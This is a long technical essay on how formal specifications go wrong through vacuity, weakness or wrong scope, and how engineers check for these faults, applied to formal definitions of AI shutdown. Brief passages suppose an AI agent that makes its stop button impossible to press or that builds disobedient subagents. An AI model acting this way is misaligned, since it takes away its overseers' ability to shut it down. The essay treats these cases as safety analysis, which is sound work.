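# Checking formal specifications for vacuity, weakness and wrong scope, and what this means for formal definitions of AI safety

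## What a formal specification is and how one can be wrong

A formal specification states, in logic or mathematics, what a system must do and what is assumed about its inputs and surroundings. The system may be a ten-line program, a processor or a network of machines. Formal verification means showing that the system satisfies its specification, usually with a computer-checked proof. Engineers have verified systems including an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, such a proof covers every input the specification allows.

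A proof that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. If the specification omits something, or includes a condition that holds for a trivial reason, the proof can still succeed. Engineers in formal methods, the field that studies such proofs, have built tools that catch some of these mistakes. The same problem arises in AI safety, where researchers write mathematical definitions of properties such as accepting shutdown, and a theorem about such a definition is only as useful as the definition itself.

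### A small program and its proof

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, worked through a program that divides one whole number, x, by another, y, by subtracting y over and over:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

When the loop stops, q should hold the quotient and r the remainder. A program state is the current value of each variable, and a trace is the sequence of states in one possible run. For x = 7 and y = 2, the pair (r, q) is (7, 0) when the loop begins, then (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3) after successive passes. The run ends there because r is now less than y.

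Hoare's specification consists of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before the program starts, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. He wrote P{Q}R for "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes". For the division program, the postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. The precondition is "true", so the inputs can be any non-negative whole numbers.

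Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines and depends on one equation, x = r + y × q. The equation holds before the loop, where r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds one to q, and (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q, so the equation stays true after any number of passes. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false. Together, these facts prove both halves of the postcondition for all x and y.

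If y = 0, subtracting y leaves r unchanged, so the loop never ends, and the postcondition would need a remainder below zero. The proof is still correct, because a specification in Hoare's notation applies only "provided that the program successfully terminates". Hoare pointed out that his rules give no way to prove that it does. A program that runs forever therefore meets every specification of this kind. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts a program only if it terminates on every input that satisfies the precondition. To be accepted, the division program would need the precondition y > 0.

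The program does satisfy the specification, but "the right answer, if there is an answer" may not be what anyone means by division. Checking the program against the formal text is verification, while gathering evidence on whether that text matches what its authors intended is validation.

### Four faults

A specification for sorting a list can easily fail to capture what its writer intended. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues start from a specification that they say many newcomers to verification would write. It requires each number in the output to be less than or equal to the next. A program that meets this specification may return [1, 42, 100] when given [1, 6, 7, 2]. A one-line program that returns the empty list for every input also passes verification, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare.

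This specification is too weak, meaning that it allows behaviour it was meant to exclude. To fix it, a second postcondition should require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each occurring the same number of times. Without the requirement on number, [2, 1, 2] could be returned as [1, 2]. With both postconditions, the only acceptable output for [1, 6, 7, 2] is [1, 2, 6, 7].

Suppose the author also requires the output to equal the input. The specification is then too strong, which means that it excludes behaviour its author meant to allow. Only an input already in order has an acceptable output, so [1, 6, 7, 2] has none. A correct sorting program will fail verification, and its developer may spend days looking for a bug in the program when the error is in the specification. The failure is at least a sign that something is wrong, whereas with the ordering-only specification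 the proof succeeds and the developer gets no warning.

The empty list also illustrates a fault called vacuity. A system satisfies a specification vacuously when some part of the specification has no effect on the result. The sorting specification consists only of a comparison between neighbours, and an empty list has no neighbours to compare. Vacuity often arises from implication. In logic, "p implies q", written p → q, is true whenever p is false, regardless of q.

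*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that if x is in the result, then x is in both inputs, and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but the empty list always satisfies it. If the result is empty, "x is in the result" is false for every x, so the implication is always true. The specification should also have required that if x is in both inputs, then x is in the result.

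At the extreme the precondition itself is impossible. If a specification covers only lists longer than ten elements and shorter than five, every program meets it, because no input exists on which a program could fail. Silva and colleagues reserve the word "vacuous" for this extreme, which is narrower than the usual sense, and they put it into a compact set of definitions. For a valid input x, take the set of outputs that the postcondition permits:

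- If that set has exactly one member for every valid input, and there is at least one valid input, the specification is strong.
- If it has more than one member for some valid input, the specification is weak.
- If it is empty for some valid input, the specification is infeasible.
- If there are no valid inputs, the specification is vacuous.

One of their examples is a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. A benchmark had labelled the program's specification strong, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. Their tool replaced the whole program with `return 0`, and Dafny verified that too. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

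A tool can often count the outputs a specification permits, because counting them doesn't require knowing what its authors wanted. But the count can't settle whether the specification is right, because "too weak" and "too strong" are judgements against an intention that the formula doesn't contain. For example, a program that looks up a name in a list with repeats might be free to return any matching position, in which case a weak specification is correct. The specification "descending order, same elements" permits exactly one output for every list, so it is strong by this definition, but it is useless to someone who wanted ascending order.

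The remaining fault is wrong scope, which means that a specification states a sound requirement over the wrong inputs, events or environments. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that turn task descriptions into specifications, gives an example about binary search, the standard method for finding a number in a sorted list. The task is to return the position of the number's first occurrence. One candidate precondition requires the list to be strictly increasing, which rules out lists with repeats, such as [1, 2, 2, 5], even though repeats are the only reason to ask for the first occurrence. A proof under this precondition does not cover [1, 2, 2, 5], so the program could return anything for that list. Another candidate precondition is too loose. It checks only the length of the list, so it allows unsorted lists, on which binary search does not work.

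Strengthening a precondition weakens the specification as a whole, because programs have to be correct on fewer inputs and so more of them pass. This can make scope faults confusing to describe. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, gives an example with two faults, each of which makes the proof easier. The example specifies a function that returns the largest number in an array. The precondition, which the paper calls "too strong", excludes empty arrays even though the function has a well-defined result for them. The postcondition is too weak because it permits any sufficiently large number.

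### Notation for systems that keep running

Preconditions and postconditions suit a program that takes an input, returns an output and stops. Lifts, network servers and robots keep running, so their specifications describe whole traces, usually in temporal logic. The definitions in this table follow Gordon's Cambridge lecture notes and Jackson's Edinburgh lecture notes, *CTL* (2023).

| Notation | Reading | When it is true |
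|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds in the present state of the trace and in every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p holds in the present state or in some later one |
| AG p | on all paths, always p | p holds in every state the system can reach from here |
| AF p | on all paths, eventually p | every path from here comes to a state where p holds |
| EF p | on some path, eventually p | at least one path from here comes to a state where p holds |

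A path here is a trace that never ends. If a system stops, we treat it as repeating its last state forever. A system satisfies a formula built from G and F when all of its traces do.

Gordon gives the example G(Req → F Ack), which means that at every point in the run, if there is a request, an acknowledgement comes at that point or later. The formula sets no deadline. Gordon notes that it also does not require a separate acknowledgement for each request, so one acknowledgement can serve for three requests.

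The branching forms are needed because G and F cannot express that something stays possible. Gordon shows this with two small systems. The larger can wait in its starting state forever, or move at any point to a second state, where p holds, and stay there. The smaller has only the starting state and waits there forever. Every run of the smaller system is also a run of the larger, so any G-and-F formula that holds on all runs of the larger also holds on all runs of the smaller. But "it is always possible to reach p", written AG(EF p), is true of the larger system and false of the smaller. Removing possible runs from a system can therefore break a specification that requires some run to exist, but not one that only sets requirements for every run.

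### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof relates one formal object to another, so it cannot show that a specification matches the intention behind it, which is not a formal object. Writing that intention out in logic would only produce a second specification, which might not match the intention either. Hoare's paper says that his techniques apply if the user's intentions can be described rigorously. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that matching a specification to intent will always be a best effort, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

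Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Each reading can be specified precisely, and a programmer could write a verified program for either. Only the person who made the request knows which reading they meant, and a proof for the other reading is of no use to them.

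A formal specification can be wrong even if it translates the user's description perfectly. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a hypothetical oracle that turns any description into the formal specification that fits it best. Because people leave things out of descriptions, the specification may still permit programs the user would reject. Comparing it with the description will not show what is missing, because the specification already includes everything in the description.

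A verifier can work out the consequences of a specification. For example, it can establish that the ordering-only sorting specification accepts [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500], but a person has to recognise that this is a mistake.

The specification is not the only thing that users of a verified system take on trust. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that reaches down to its C code and on some processors to the binary, publish a list. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* it includes:

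- about 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors
- the hardware, and the code that manages its caches and address translation
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up
- the good behaviour of any device that can write to memory directly

Hoare said in 1969 that the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, would need a proof of its own. The seL4 proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct on processors where an automatic tool checks the compiler's output. It still assumes that the logic is consistent and that the proof-checking program is sound, though the developers advise worrying about the other assumptions first.

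The developers know that one assumption on the list is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing. The theorem therefore holds only for the channels in the model, as the developers state openly. The list does not include the assumption that the specification is the one users need. Strictly, it should not, since the theorem is true either way, but anyone who relies on the kernel still has to trust that the specification is the right one.

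### The stop-button rule

A formal alignment definition is a mathematical condition meant to capture an informal safety aim, called the desideratum. Shutdown has several such definitions, but the desideratum itself is in dispute. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. The paper instead asks for shutdown on request, in specified circumstances. It drops the ban on causing requests because an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

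Carey and Everitt give a fully mathematical version in *Human Control* (2023). They model a causal chain in which an agent makes a first decision, a human may request shutdown, the agent decides whether to obey, the system does or does not shut down, and the outcome has some value for the human. They separate the decision to obey from the shutdown itself because an agent that had earlier built other, disobedient agents might be unable to switch everything off. An agent solves the problem if the human's expected utility is not negative. They also define a condition called shutdown instructability. Its first clause, as summarized in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), is that the agent always shuts down when requested.

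In temporal logic the simplest version of that requirement is

G(press → F off)

Here "press" is true in any state where someone presses the stop button, and "off" is true in any state where the agent is off. The rule is that whenever someone presses the button, the agent eventually turns off. None of these papers states the rule this way. It is a direct translation of Thornley's button requirement into the notation of software verification, and it has the same logical form as Gordon's rule about requests and acknowledgements.

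## 1975 to 1993: correct proofs of wrong specifications, and the first sanity properties

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a short text-formatting program as an example of how to construct programs systematically. Its input is a text of words separated by blanks or newlines. The program should break lines only at these separators, fit as much as possible on each line, and keep every line within a maximum length.

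Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, analysed a series of errors in this program. Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz summarized them in "Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies", the appendix to Gerhart (1976), *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*. One error is that the program can fail to print the last word of the text. It holds each word in a buffer until it reaches the blank or newline that follows, so if the text ends without one, the last word stays in the buffer. The program can also print stray blanks and line breaks at the start, and it has no explicit provision for stopping.

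Some of the problems came from the requirements, which do not specify how a text ends or whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. Naur's reasoning also relied on the claim that a blank or newline always comes before the word in the buffer. For the first word, that is true only if the text begins with a blank or newline, which the requirements do not guarantee.

In 1971 Ralph London corrected one of the errors and proved several properties of the result, in one of the earliest published attempts to prove a realistic program correct. Given "the cat" with nothing after the final t, his version prints "the" and halts with "cat" still in the buffer. This behavior is consistent with everything he proved, because his lemmas concern the words the program prints, and none requires it to print every word. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought an ordinary test might have exposed the fault.

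Goodenough and Gerhart tried to fix the requirements by rewriting them in more careful English, but concluded that any full statement of the problem would be either ambiguous or far too long. They also published a *Correction* to their paper after a reader, H. C. Lauer, found mistakes in one of its program listings.

### Absurd programs

Gerhart and Yelowitz listed a dozen such cases from papers and textbooks, and said that they had come across them in the course of normal reading. In some of them the proof was fine and the specification was wrong. Three separate works used a program that tests whether a number A is prime. It should set J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal output condition was:

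```
(J = 0  →  no k with 2 ≤ k < A divides A)
and
(J = 1  →  I divides A)
```

I is the program's own counter. The one-line program `J := 2` meets this condition because both implications are true when J is neither 0 nor 1. The program `I := 1; J := 1` also meets it. This program marks every number as composite, and the condition accepts that because 1 divides every number. A third program meets the condition by setting J to 0 and then changing A, the number being tested, to 1, which the condition doesn't forbid. The corrected version requires that J be 0 or 1, that A have a divisor between 2 and A − 1 when J is 1, and that A keep its original value.

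Gerhart and Yelowitz pointed to a clue that the authors had missed. The specification assumes a lower bound on A, but the program can be proved correct without that assumption. They wrote that someone proving the program by hand would probably notice an unused assumption, while someone who did not closely inspect a machine-made proof could miss it.

Gerhart had made a similar mistake. In her 1972 dissertation she proved correct a program that builds magic squares, which are grids whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification left out the requirement that an N × N square contain each number from 1 to N² once, so a grid of zeros satisfies it. She had become absorbed in the number theory that the proof needed and forgot the requirement. She and Yelowitz discovered the error when they heard about a professor who had set the same incomplete problem as homework.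 A student had handed in a program that fills the grid with zeros, and the furious professor had to admit that it met the requirements.

Cases like these led them to propose what they called the absurd program test. The tester looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without a solution in mind. If that program obviously fails to do the job, the specification is inadequate. They also suggested writing a second version in a different form and proving that the two agree, and giving the specification to a critical reader who does not know the problem.

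### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, made a broader attack on program proofs. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, discussed it and used the result. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls from their article that even in mathematics, only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year go through this process. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a formal verification of a large program never does, because it is too long and dull for anyone to read. They also denied that proofs of small textbook algorithms would add up to proofs of billing or ticketing systems, whose specifications are complex and keep changing.

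Readers of the journal *Communications of the ACM* took both sides. One with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed completely with the article. Leonard Zettel wrote in a letter to the editor that if anything could bridge the gap between small programs and large ones, it was writing programs clear enough for people to read. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to how the article framed the choice. In a later note on his own letter to the editor, he wrote that the article made some excellent observations but contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering that ignored verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

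The cases that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected give some support to each side. Reviewers and readers had overlooked errors in published work for years, so a social process does not guarantee correctness either. Gerhart and Yelowitz repeat an anecdote about a result in algebraic number theory that had three independent published proofs before someone published a counterexample. But people found the faults in the specifications, some by accident, and no proof had exposed them. The argument is stronger against unread specifications than against unread proofs, because a computer can check a proof but cannot check whether a specification matches what its writers intended.

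### The moon over Greenland

Sound reasoning can also fail because the machine behaves differently from how the author assumed. Gerhart and Yelowitz found an example in a textbook section meant to persuade readers that careful reasoning is a better guide than extensive testing. A loop searches a table of N entries, continuing while the index I ≤ N and entry I differs from the key. If the key is absent, the index eventually reaches N + 1. The first condition is then false, so logically the second no longer matters. But every PL/I compiler except one evaluated the second condition anyway, and the program failed when it tried to read entry N + 1, which did not exist.

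*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, bases a general argument on this kind of mismatch. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

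Smith argued that a proof would not have prevented the alarm. Designers first form a model that leaves out most of the world, then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the specification and program agree. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification and program will leave it out too. Smith said that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, and he wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

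He gave a smaller example that doesn't involve the outside world. A program is supposed to factor a number C, and its specification requires A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that provably meets the specification may return 1 and 14. Ruling out 1 still allows −1 and −14. Ruling out negative numbers as well would make the specification too strong, because a prime such as 7 would have no acceptable answer.

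Specifying a household refrigerator is harder. Smith imagined a contract that requires an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and limits the price and power consumption. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, while a good refrigerator would violate them as soon as its owner unplugged it or put a working toaster inside.

In a reply, Ladkin called Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic" and questioned the step from "designers use models" to "rigorous verification is impossible". Smith acknowledged that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces people to make their model explicit and often reveals mistakes. Others have taken up Smith's main point. A blog post by egdaylight quotes a column by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements and that formal verification can show only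 "the consistency of two formal models".

Smith's premise seems right, but his two main examples call for different remedies. A reader can find the fault in the factoring specification from the formula alone, by checking whether it allows A to equal 1. Studying the warning system's formulas, however carefully, would not have revealed that they left out the moon.

### Putative theorems

Engineers developed a systematic way to check a specification. An engineer states something that ought to follow from it, called a putative theorem or a challenge, and tries to prove it. This statement is a sanity property, and a failed proof is a reason to look at the specification again. *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (Rushby, 1993), a report written mainly for the officials who certify aircraft in the United States, explains why this works. Anyone who accepts a specification must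 also accept everything that follows from it, which is far more than what is written down.

Rushby uses the example of a stack, a store in which the last item put in is the first to come out. "Push" adds an item e to a stack s, and "pop" removes the top item. One axiom relates them:

pop(push(e, s)) = s

A natural putative theorem is that a stack is never empty just after a push, or push(e, s) ≠ empty. It does not follow from the axiom, which allows a stack that stores nothing. If push and pop both do nothing, pop(push(e, s)) is still s, so the axiom holds, but pushing an item onto the empty stack leaves it empty.

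The obvious repair is to add an operation "top" that reads the top item, with the axiom top(push(e, s)) = e. This rules out the do-nothing stack, because pushing 3 and pushing 5 would leave the same stack, and "top" would have to return both numbers. The putative theorem still does not follow. Each stack could be an endless column of numbers, with "empty" as the column of all zeros. Push puts a number on top of the column, pop takes it off and top reads it, so both axioms hold. But pushing a 0 onto "empty" gives a column of all zeros, which is "empty" again.

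Rushby's version closes the gap with types, which state what sort of value each operation takes and returns. He declares that push always returns a non-empty stack and that pop accepts only non-empty stacks. The putative theorem then follows at once, and the checking tool rejects the expression pop(empty). A more demanding challenge is that two pushes followed by two pops restore the original stack:

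pop(pop(push(x, push(y, s)))) = s

By the axiom, the inner pop removes x and leaves push(y, s), and the outer pop then leaves s. The tool also requires a proof that the outer pop receives a non-empty stack, which it does because push(y, s) is the result of a push.

A failed proof does not always mean a faulty specification. The proposed theorem may be mistaken, or a proof may exist that nobody has found. For the stack, no proof exists, because the column of zeros satisfies the axioms and violates the theorem.

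The same technique would have caught some of the errors of the 1970s. "J is 0 or 1" should follow from the output condition of the prime test, but it does not, because J = 2 also satisfies the condition. For Naur's problem, the theorem to try proving was that every word of the input appears in the output.

### Contradictory axioms

A successful proof is worthless if the axioms contradict each other. The implication "(A and not A) → B" is true for any statement B, because its first part is always false. So if the axioms yield both A and not A, B follows, and every putative theorem can be proved, including the false ones. Contradictory assumptions have since turned up in theorems written by AI models as well.

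Rushby shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an axiom in a specification says that square(i) = i × i and that the function "square" is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different results. The square of both 2 and −2 is 4, so the axiom implies that 2 = −2, which contradicts arithmetic. An untyped system gives no automatic warning. If the author instead declares "one-to-one" as part of the function's type in PVS, the specification language that Rushby uses, PVS requires a proof that i × i = j × j implies i = j. The author discovers the mistake because no such proof exists.

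Engineers can show that the axioms are consistent by exhibiting a model, which in logic means a structure that makes all the axioms true. No structure makes a statement both true and false, so axioms that have a model cannot contradict each other. Searching for a contradiction and finding none does not prove consistency. For the stack, finite lists provide a model. "Empty" is the list [ ], and pushing 3 onto [5, 8] gives [3, 5, 8]. Top then returns 3, and pop returns [5, 8]. Both axioms hold for every list, and no push produces [ ].

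The other safeguard Rushby describes is to use definitions instead of axioms wherever possible. A definition introduces a new concept in terms of old ones. For example, the absolute value of x can be defined as −x if x is negative and x otherwise. A definition that follows the rules of the specification language cannot create a contradiction. Those rules have to restrict functions defined in terms of themselves, because a "definition" such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 would give 0 = 1. One common rule is that some measure of the input must get smaller each time the function refers to itself.

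Consistency is a weak check, however. The stack that stores nothing also satisfies the axiom about push and pop, which proves the axiom consistent but also shows how little it rules out.

Proving putative theorems is a stronger test, but it covers only the properties someone thinks to check. Gerhart and Yelowitz noted three facts that people often use when they prove that a sorting program rearranges its input: every list is a rearrangement of itself, swapping two elements gives a rearrangement, and a rearrangement of a rearrangement is again one. All three would still hold as putative theorems if "rearrangement" were wrongly defined as "has the same sum", and under that definition [4, 4, 4, 4] is a correctly sorted version of [1, 6, 7, 2].

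The absurd program test requires less foresight because the tester need not know in advance which requirement is missing, but someone still has to think of the absurd program. Tools began to generate some of the questions themselves only in the 1990s, with automatic vacuity tests.

An engineer might have tried to prove that the Thule radar system raises no alarm unless a missile is in flight. The proof could have succeeded in a model where only missiles return radar echoes. Finding the fault required someone to ask what else in the sky reflects radar.

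## 1994 to 2015: vacuity checking and interesting witnesses

Model checking is an automatic way to verify systems with finitely many states, such as the control logic of a processor. An engineer describes the system as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each possible step, and writes the specification as a formula of temporal logic. A program called the model checker then checks whether the system satisfies the formula, so nobody has to write a proof by hand.

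Take a small circuit that controls access to a shared resource. It has three states: idle; waiting, in which someone has made a request and "req" is true; and serving, in which "grant" is true. From idle the circuit can stay idle or move to waiting. From waiting it always moves to serving, and from serving it returns to idle. The specification is that every request eventually gets a grant:

AG(req → AF grant)

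The circuit satisfies the specification. Suppose a designer had drawn the arrow from waiting back to idle instead. The model checker would report a failure and print a counterexample, which is a trace that breaks the specification. Here the trace is idle, waiting, then idle forever. The designer can follow it to the step where the circuit went wrong.

Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, observed that most model checkers offered no evidence for a positive answer. They granted that this may seem reasonable, because a positive answer means that the system is correct with respect to the specification. But suppose the model of the faulty circuit's surroundings mistakenly keeps the request line at zero. Then req is never true, the circuit never leaves idle, and AG(req → AF grant) holds. The bad arrow is still there, but the engineer gets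 the same answer as for a correct circuit.

### Antecedent failure

Logicians call the "if" part of an implication its antecedent. In a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor, Beatty and Bryant named this kind of empty pass "antecedent failure". Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, say that a formula of the form AG(p → q) suffers from antecedent failure if the system has no state in which p is true.

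An engineer who suspects the problem can write an extra formula by hand to check for it. For example, EF req is true if the system can reach a state with a request. In 2003, Armoni and colleagues called this approach "rather unsystematic" and believed that most of industry still relied on it. One commercial tool, FormalCheck, ran sanity checks, including a search for trigger conditions that never occurred.

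In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, published an automatic method for detecting vacuity, followed by a fuller account in 2001. They were addressing a practical problem. In a passage that Gurfinkel and Chechik quote, the IBM group reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design, and that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment (the engineers' model of whatever surrounds the circuit).

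Later papers repeat the 20% figure to explain why vacuity matters. The figure summarizes what one group had seen at one company, not the result of a controlled study, and the statement gives no number of designs or specifications and no criterion for a "real problem". It also concerns first runs, when the models are at their roughest, so it is not an error rate for finished hardware. Still, the group had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its colleagues' checks were vacuous, and even half that rate would be a good reason to distrust a first pass.

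The IBM group also extended the idea from implications to temporal formulas in general. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula, such as "AF grant" in the example. A pass is vacuous if some subformula has no effect on it, meaning that the system would still pass whatever formula replaced that subformula. With the request line stuck at zero, the circuit would still pass if an engineer replaced "AF grant" with any other formula, including its negation.

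Checking this definition directly would never finish, because there are infinitely many formulas to substitute. The IBM method avoided the problem only for a limited class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi published a general method in 1999 that needs only one substitution for each place in the formula.

### The replacement test

Their test starts from a formula that the system is already known to satisfy.

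1. Choose one occurrence of a subformula and count the negations around it. An even number, including zero, gives it positive polarity, and an odd number gives it negative polarity. Since p → q is shorthand for "not p, or q", the left side of an implication is under one extra negation.
2. If the occurrence is positive, replace it with "false". If it is negative, replace it with "true".
3. Run the model checker on the new formula. If the system still satisfies it, the subformula had no effect and the original pass was vacuous.

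One substitution is enough because a subformula's polarity determines which replacement makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. Making a positive subformula true in fewer states can't make the whole formula easier to satisfy, so replacing it with "false", which is true in no state, makes the formula hardest to satisfy. A system that satisfies the resulting formula also satisfies the original and the formula produced by any other replacement. For a negative subformula, the same holds with "true".

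In AG(req → AF grant), "grant" is positive. Replacing it gives AG(req → AF false). "Eventually false" can never be true, so the implication holds only where req is false, and the formula reduces to

AG ¬req

or "there is never a request". "Req" is negative, and replacing it gives AG(true → AF grant), which reduces to

AG AF grant

or "grants keep coming forever, whether or not anyone asks".

The circuit with the stuck request line satisfies AG ¬req, so its pass was vacuous. The working circuit can receive a request, and it can also sit idle forever without granting anything. It therefore satisfies neither formula, and its pass was not vacuous in either signal. The handwritten check EF req is the negation of AG ¬req, so it detects the stuck line but would miss a circuit that grants on a fixed schedule and ignores requests.

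The test automatically checks for the kind of clue Gerhart and Yelowitz spotted in the prime-number proof, an assumption the proof never used.

When a replacement fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, which is a run of a system that meets its original specification. The counterexample to AG ¬req contains a request, and since the circuit satisfies AG(req → AF grant), a grant must follow. This gives the engineer an example of the circuit doing what the specification requires. An interesting witness is a run of this kind on which every part of the specification matters. Not every counterexample is an interesting witness, as three runs of the working circuit show. On a single run, AG and AF become G and F.

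| Run of the circuit | G ¬req | G F grant |
|---|---|---|
| idle forever | true | false |
| idle, waiting, serving, repeated forever | false | true |
| idle, waiting, serving, then idle forever | false | false |

On the run that stays idle, the grant doesn't matter, because there is no request to answer. Grants keep coming on the run that repeats forever, so the request doesn't matter there. Only the last run violates both strengthened formulas, so it is the interesting witness. A model checker can find it with a single check of "G ¬req or G F grant", since a trace violates an "or" only by violating both halves.

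Some systems have no such trace even though every part of the formula affects whether it holds. For example, a circuit might make one choice at the start, either to stay idle forever or to handle requests without pause forever. Both strengthened formulas fail, but on different runs, so the engineer needs two traces to see why each signal matters.

The vacuity papers are about hardware, not AI agents, but the test applies unchanged to the stop-button rule, G(press → F off). Replacing "off" with false gives G ¬press, and replacing "press" with true gives G F off. If a model of an agent satisfies G ¬press, a proof of the rule provides no evidence about what the agent does when someone presses the button. The test also doesn't distinguish a model in which nobody happens to press the button from one in which the agent has made pressing it impossible.

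A vacuity check changes the formula and keeps the system fixed, whereas specification coverage, developed over the same years, changes the system and checks whether the formula still holds.

### Run times and results at Intel

Checking each replacement takes roughly as long as the original check. For formulas about single traces, the time grows in proportion to the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. This is tolerable because the systems are enormous and the formulas are short. Longer formulas also have more possible replacements, but many are unnecessary. If a subformula has no effect, neither does anything inside it. Where "A and B" has positive polarity, replacing A with "false" makes the whole conjunction false, so that check gives the same result as replacing the conjunction with "false".

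Armoni and colleagues built the test into a verification tool at Intel and published run times for seven properties from processor designs. For one property, the original check took 1,936 seconds and the vacuity checks took 2,051. For another, the times were 611 and 16,132 seconds. A third property produced 129 formulas to check, and the model checker timed out on them after more than 18 hours.

They found that a bounded model checker, which searches for counterexamples up to a given length, can save time when a pass is not vacuous. In that case the strengthened formulas fail, and a bounded model checker is good at finding failures. On the property that had needed 16,132 seconds, it refuted all four strengthened formulas in 25 seconds. It helps less when the pass is vacuous, because there is no counterexample to find and the search goes on to longer and longer traces.

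The Intel group reported that vacuity checks were effective mostly when engineers had pruned a design and added assumptions about its inputs to make it small enough for the model checker. Sometimes this removes the part that a specification is about, and the specification then holds because nothing is left to contradict it. In one of their designs, a wrong assumption about the environment held a signal at a constant value, so a property about two consecutive events passed vacuously. The checks also found redundant parts of specifications. Like IBM's figure, this is a company's account of its own practice, but both companies found faults in the environment model.

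How a tool reports the problem also matters. In the Intel example, the most useful output was the original property with one large subformula replaced, because the engineer could see at once which event never happened. A report about a single signal inside that subformula was correct but much harder to read. Armoni and colleagues therefore recommended checking large subformulas as well as individual signals, even though checking the signals alone is enough to determine whether a property is vacuous.

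### Disputes over "no effect"

The replacement test treats each occurrence of a subformula separately, so it can miss vacuity when the same signal appears more than once. Armoni and colleagues give the example G(p → p), which is true of every system regardless of p. Replacing only the left-hand p with "true" gives G p, and replacing only the right-hand p with "false" gives G ¬p. A system may fail both, in which case the test does not flag G(p → p) as vacuous.

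The natural repair, replacing every p at once with a constant, can fail when p occurs both positively and negatively, because neither "true" nor "false" is then the harshest choice. In p → X p, where X means "at the next step", p is negative on the left and positive on the right. The formula is true whether p is replaced by "true" or by "false" throughout, yet it depends on p, because it fails on any trace where p is true now and false one step later.

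In the IBM group's definition, called syntactic vacuity, p can be replaced by any formula in the logic. This gives an awkward result for a property that Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss, "if p is true now, it will be true at the next step", which for a single trace is G(p → X p). Suppose a system has only one state, which repeats forever and in which p is true. Every moment of its run is the same, so any formula about the present and future is either always true or always false. The property therefore holds whatever formula replaces p, and the pass counts as vacuous.

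Suppose we add a signal q that alternates between true and false and has no connection with p. Replacing p with q gives G(q → X q), which fails, so the pass is no longer vacuous, even though p and the property are unchanged. Extending the logic can have the same effect. With an operator that refers to the previous step, we can write a formula that means "this is the first step", which is true at the first step and false at the next. Replacing p with this formula also makes the property fail.

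Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity instead, in which p may take any pattern of values over time, even one that no formula describes. On the one-state system, p could be true at the first moment and false at the second, which breaks the property, so p matters with or without q. A model checker can test this by replacing p with a new variable that is free to be true or false at each step. Armoni and colleagues also considered attaching the values to the system's states instead of to moments in time. They rejected this because it yields vacuity too easily, and because the computation it needs grows so steeply with the size of the system that they called it completely impractical.

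Gurfinkel and Chechik then found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness for branching formulas. Their example is the property that, at every point, p is either true in all possible next states or false in all of them. In the one-state system there is only ever one next state, so the property holds for every pattern of values of p, and p seems not to matter. A second system has two identical copies of that state and can move to either one at each step. Every temporal formula has the same truth value in both systems, but if p is made true in one copy and false in the other, the property fails, so p does matter in the second system.

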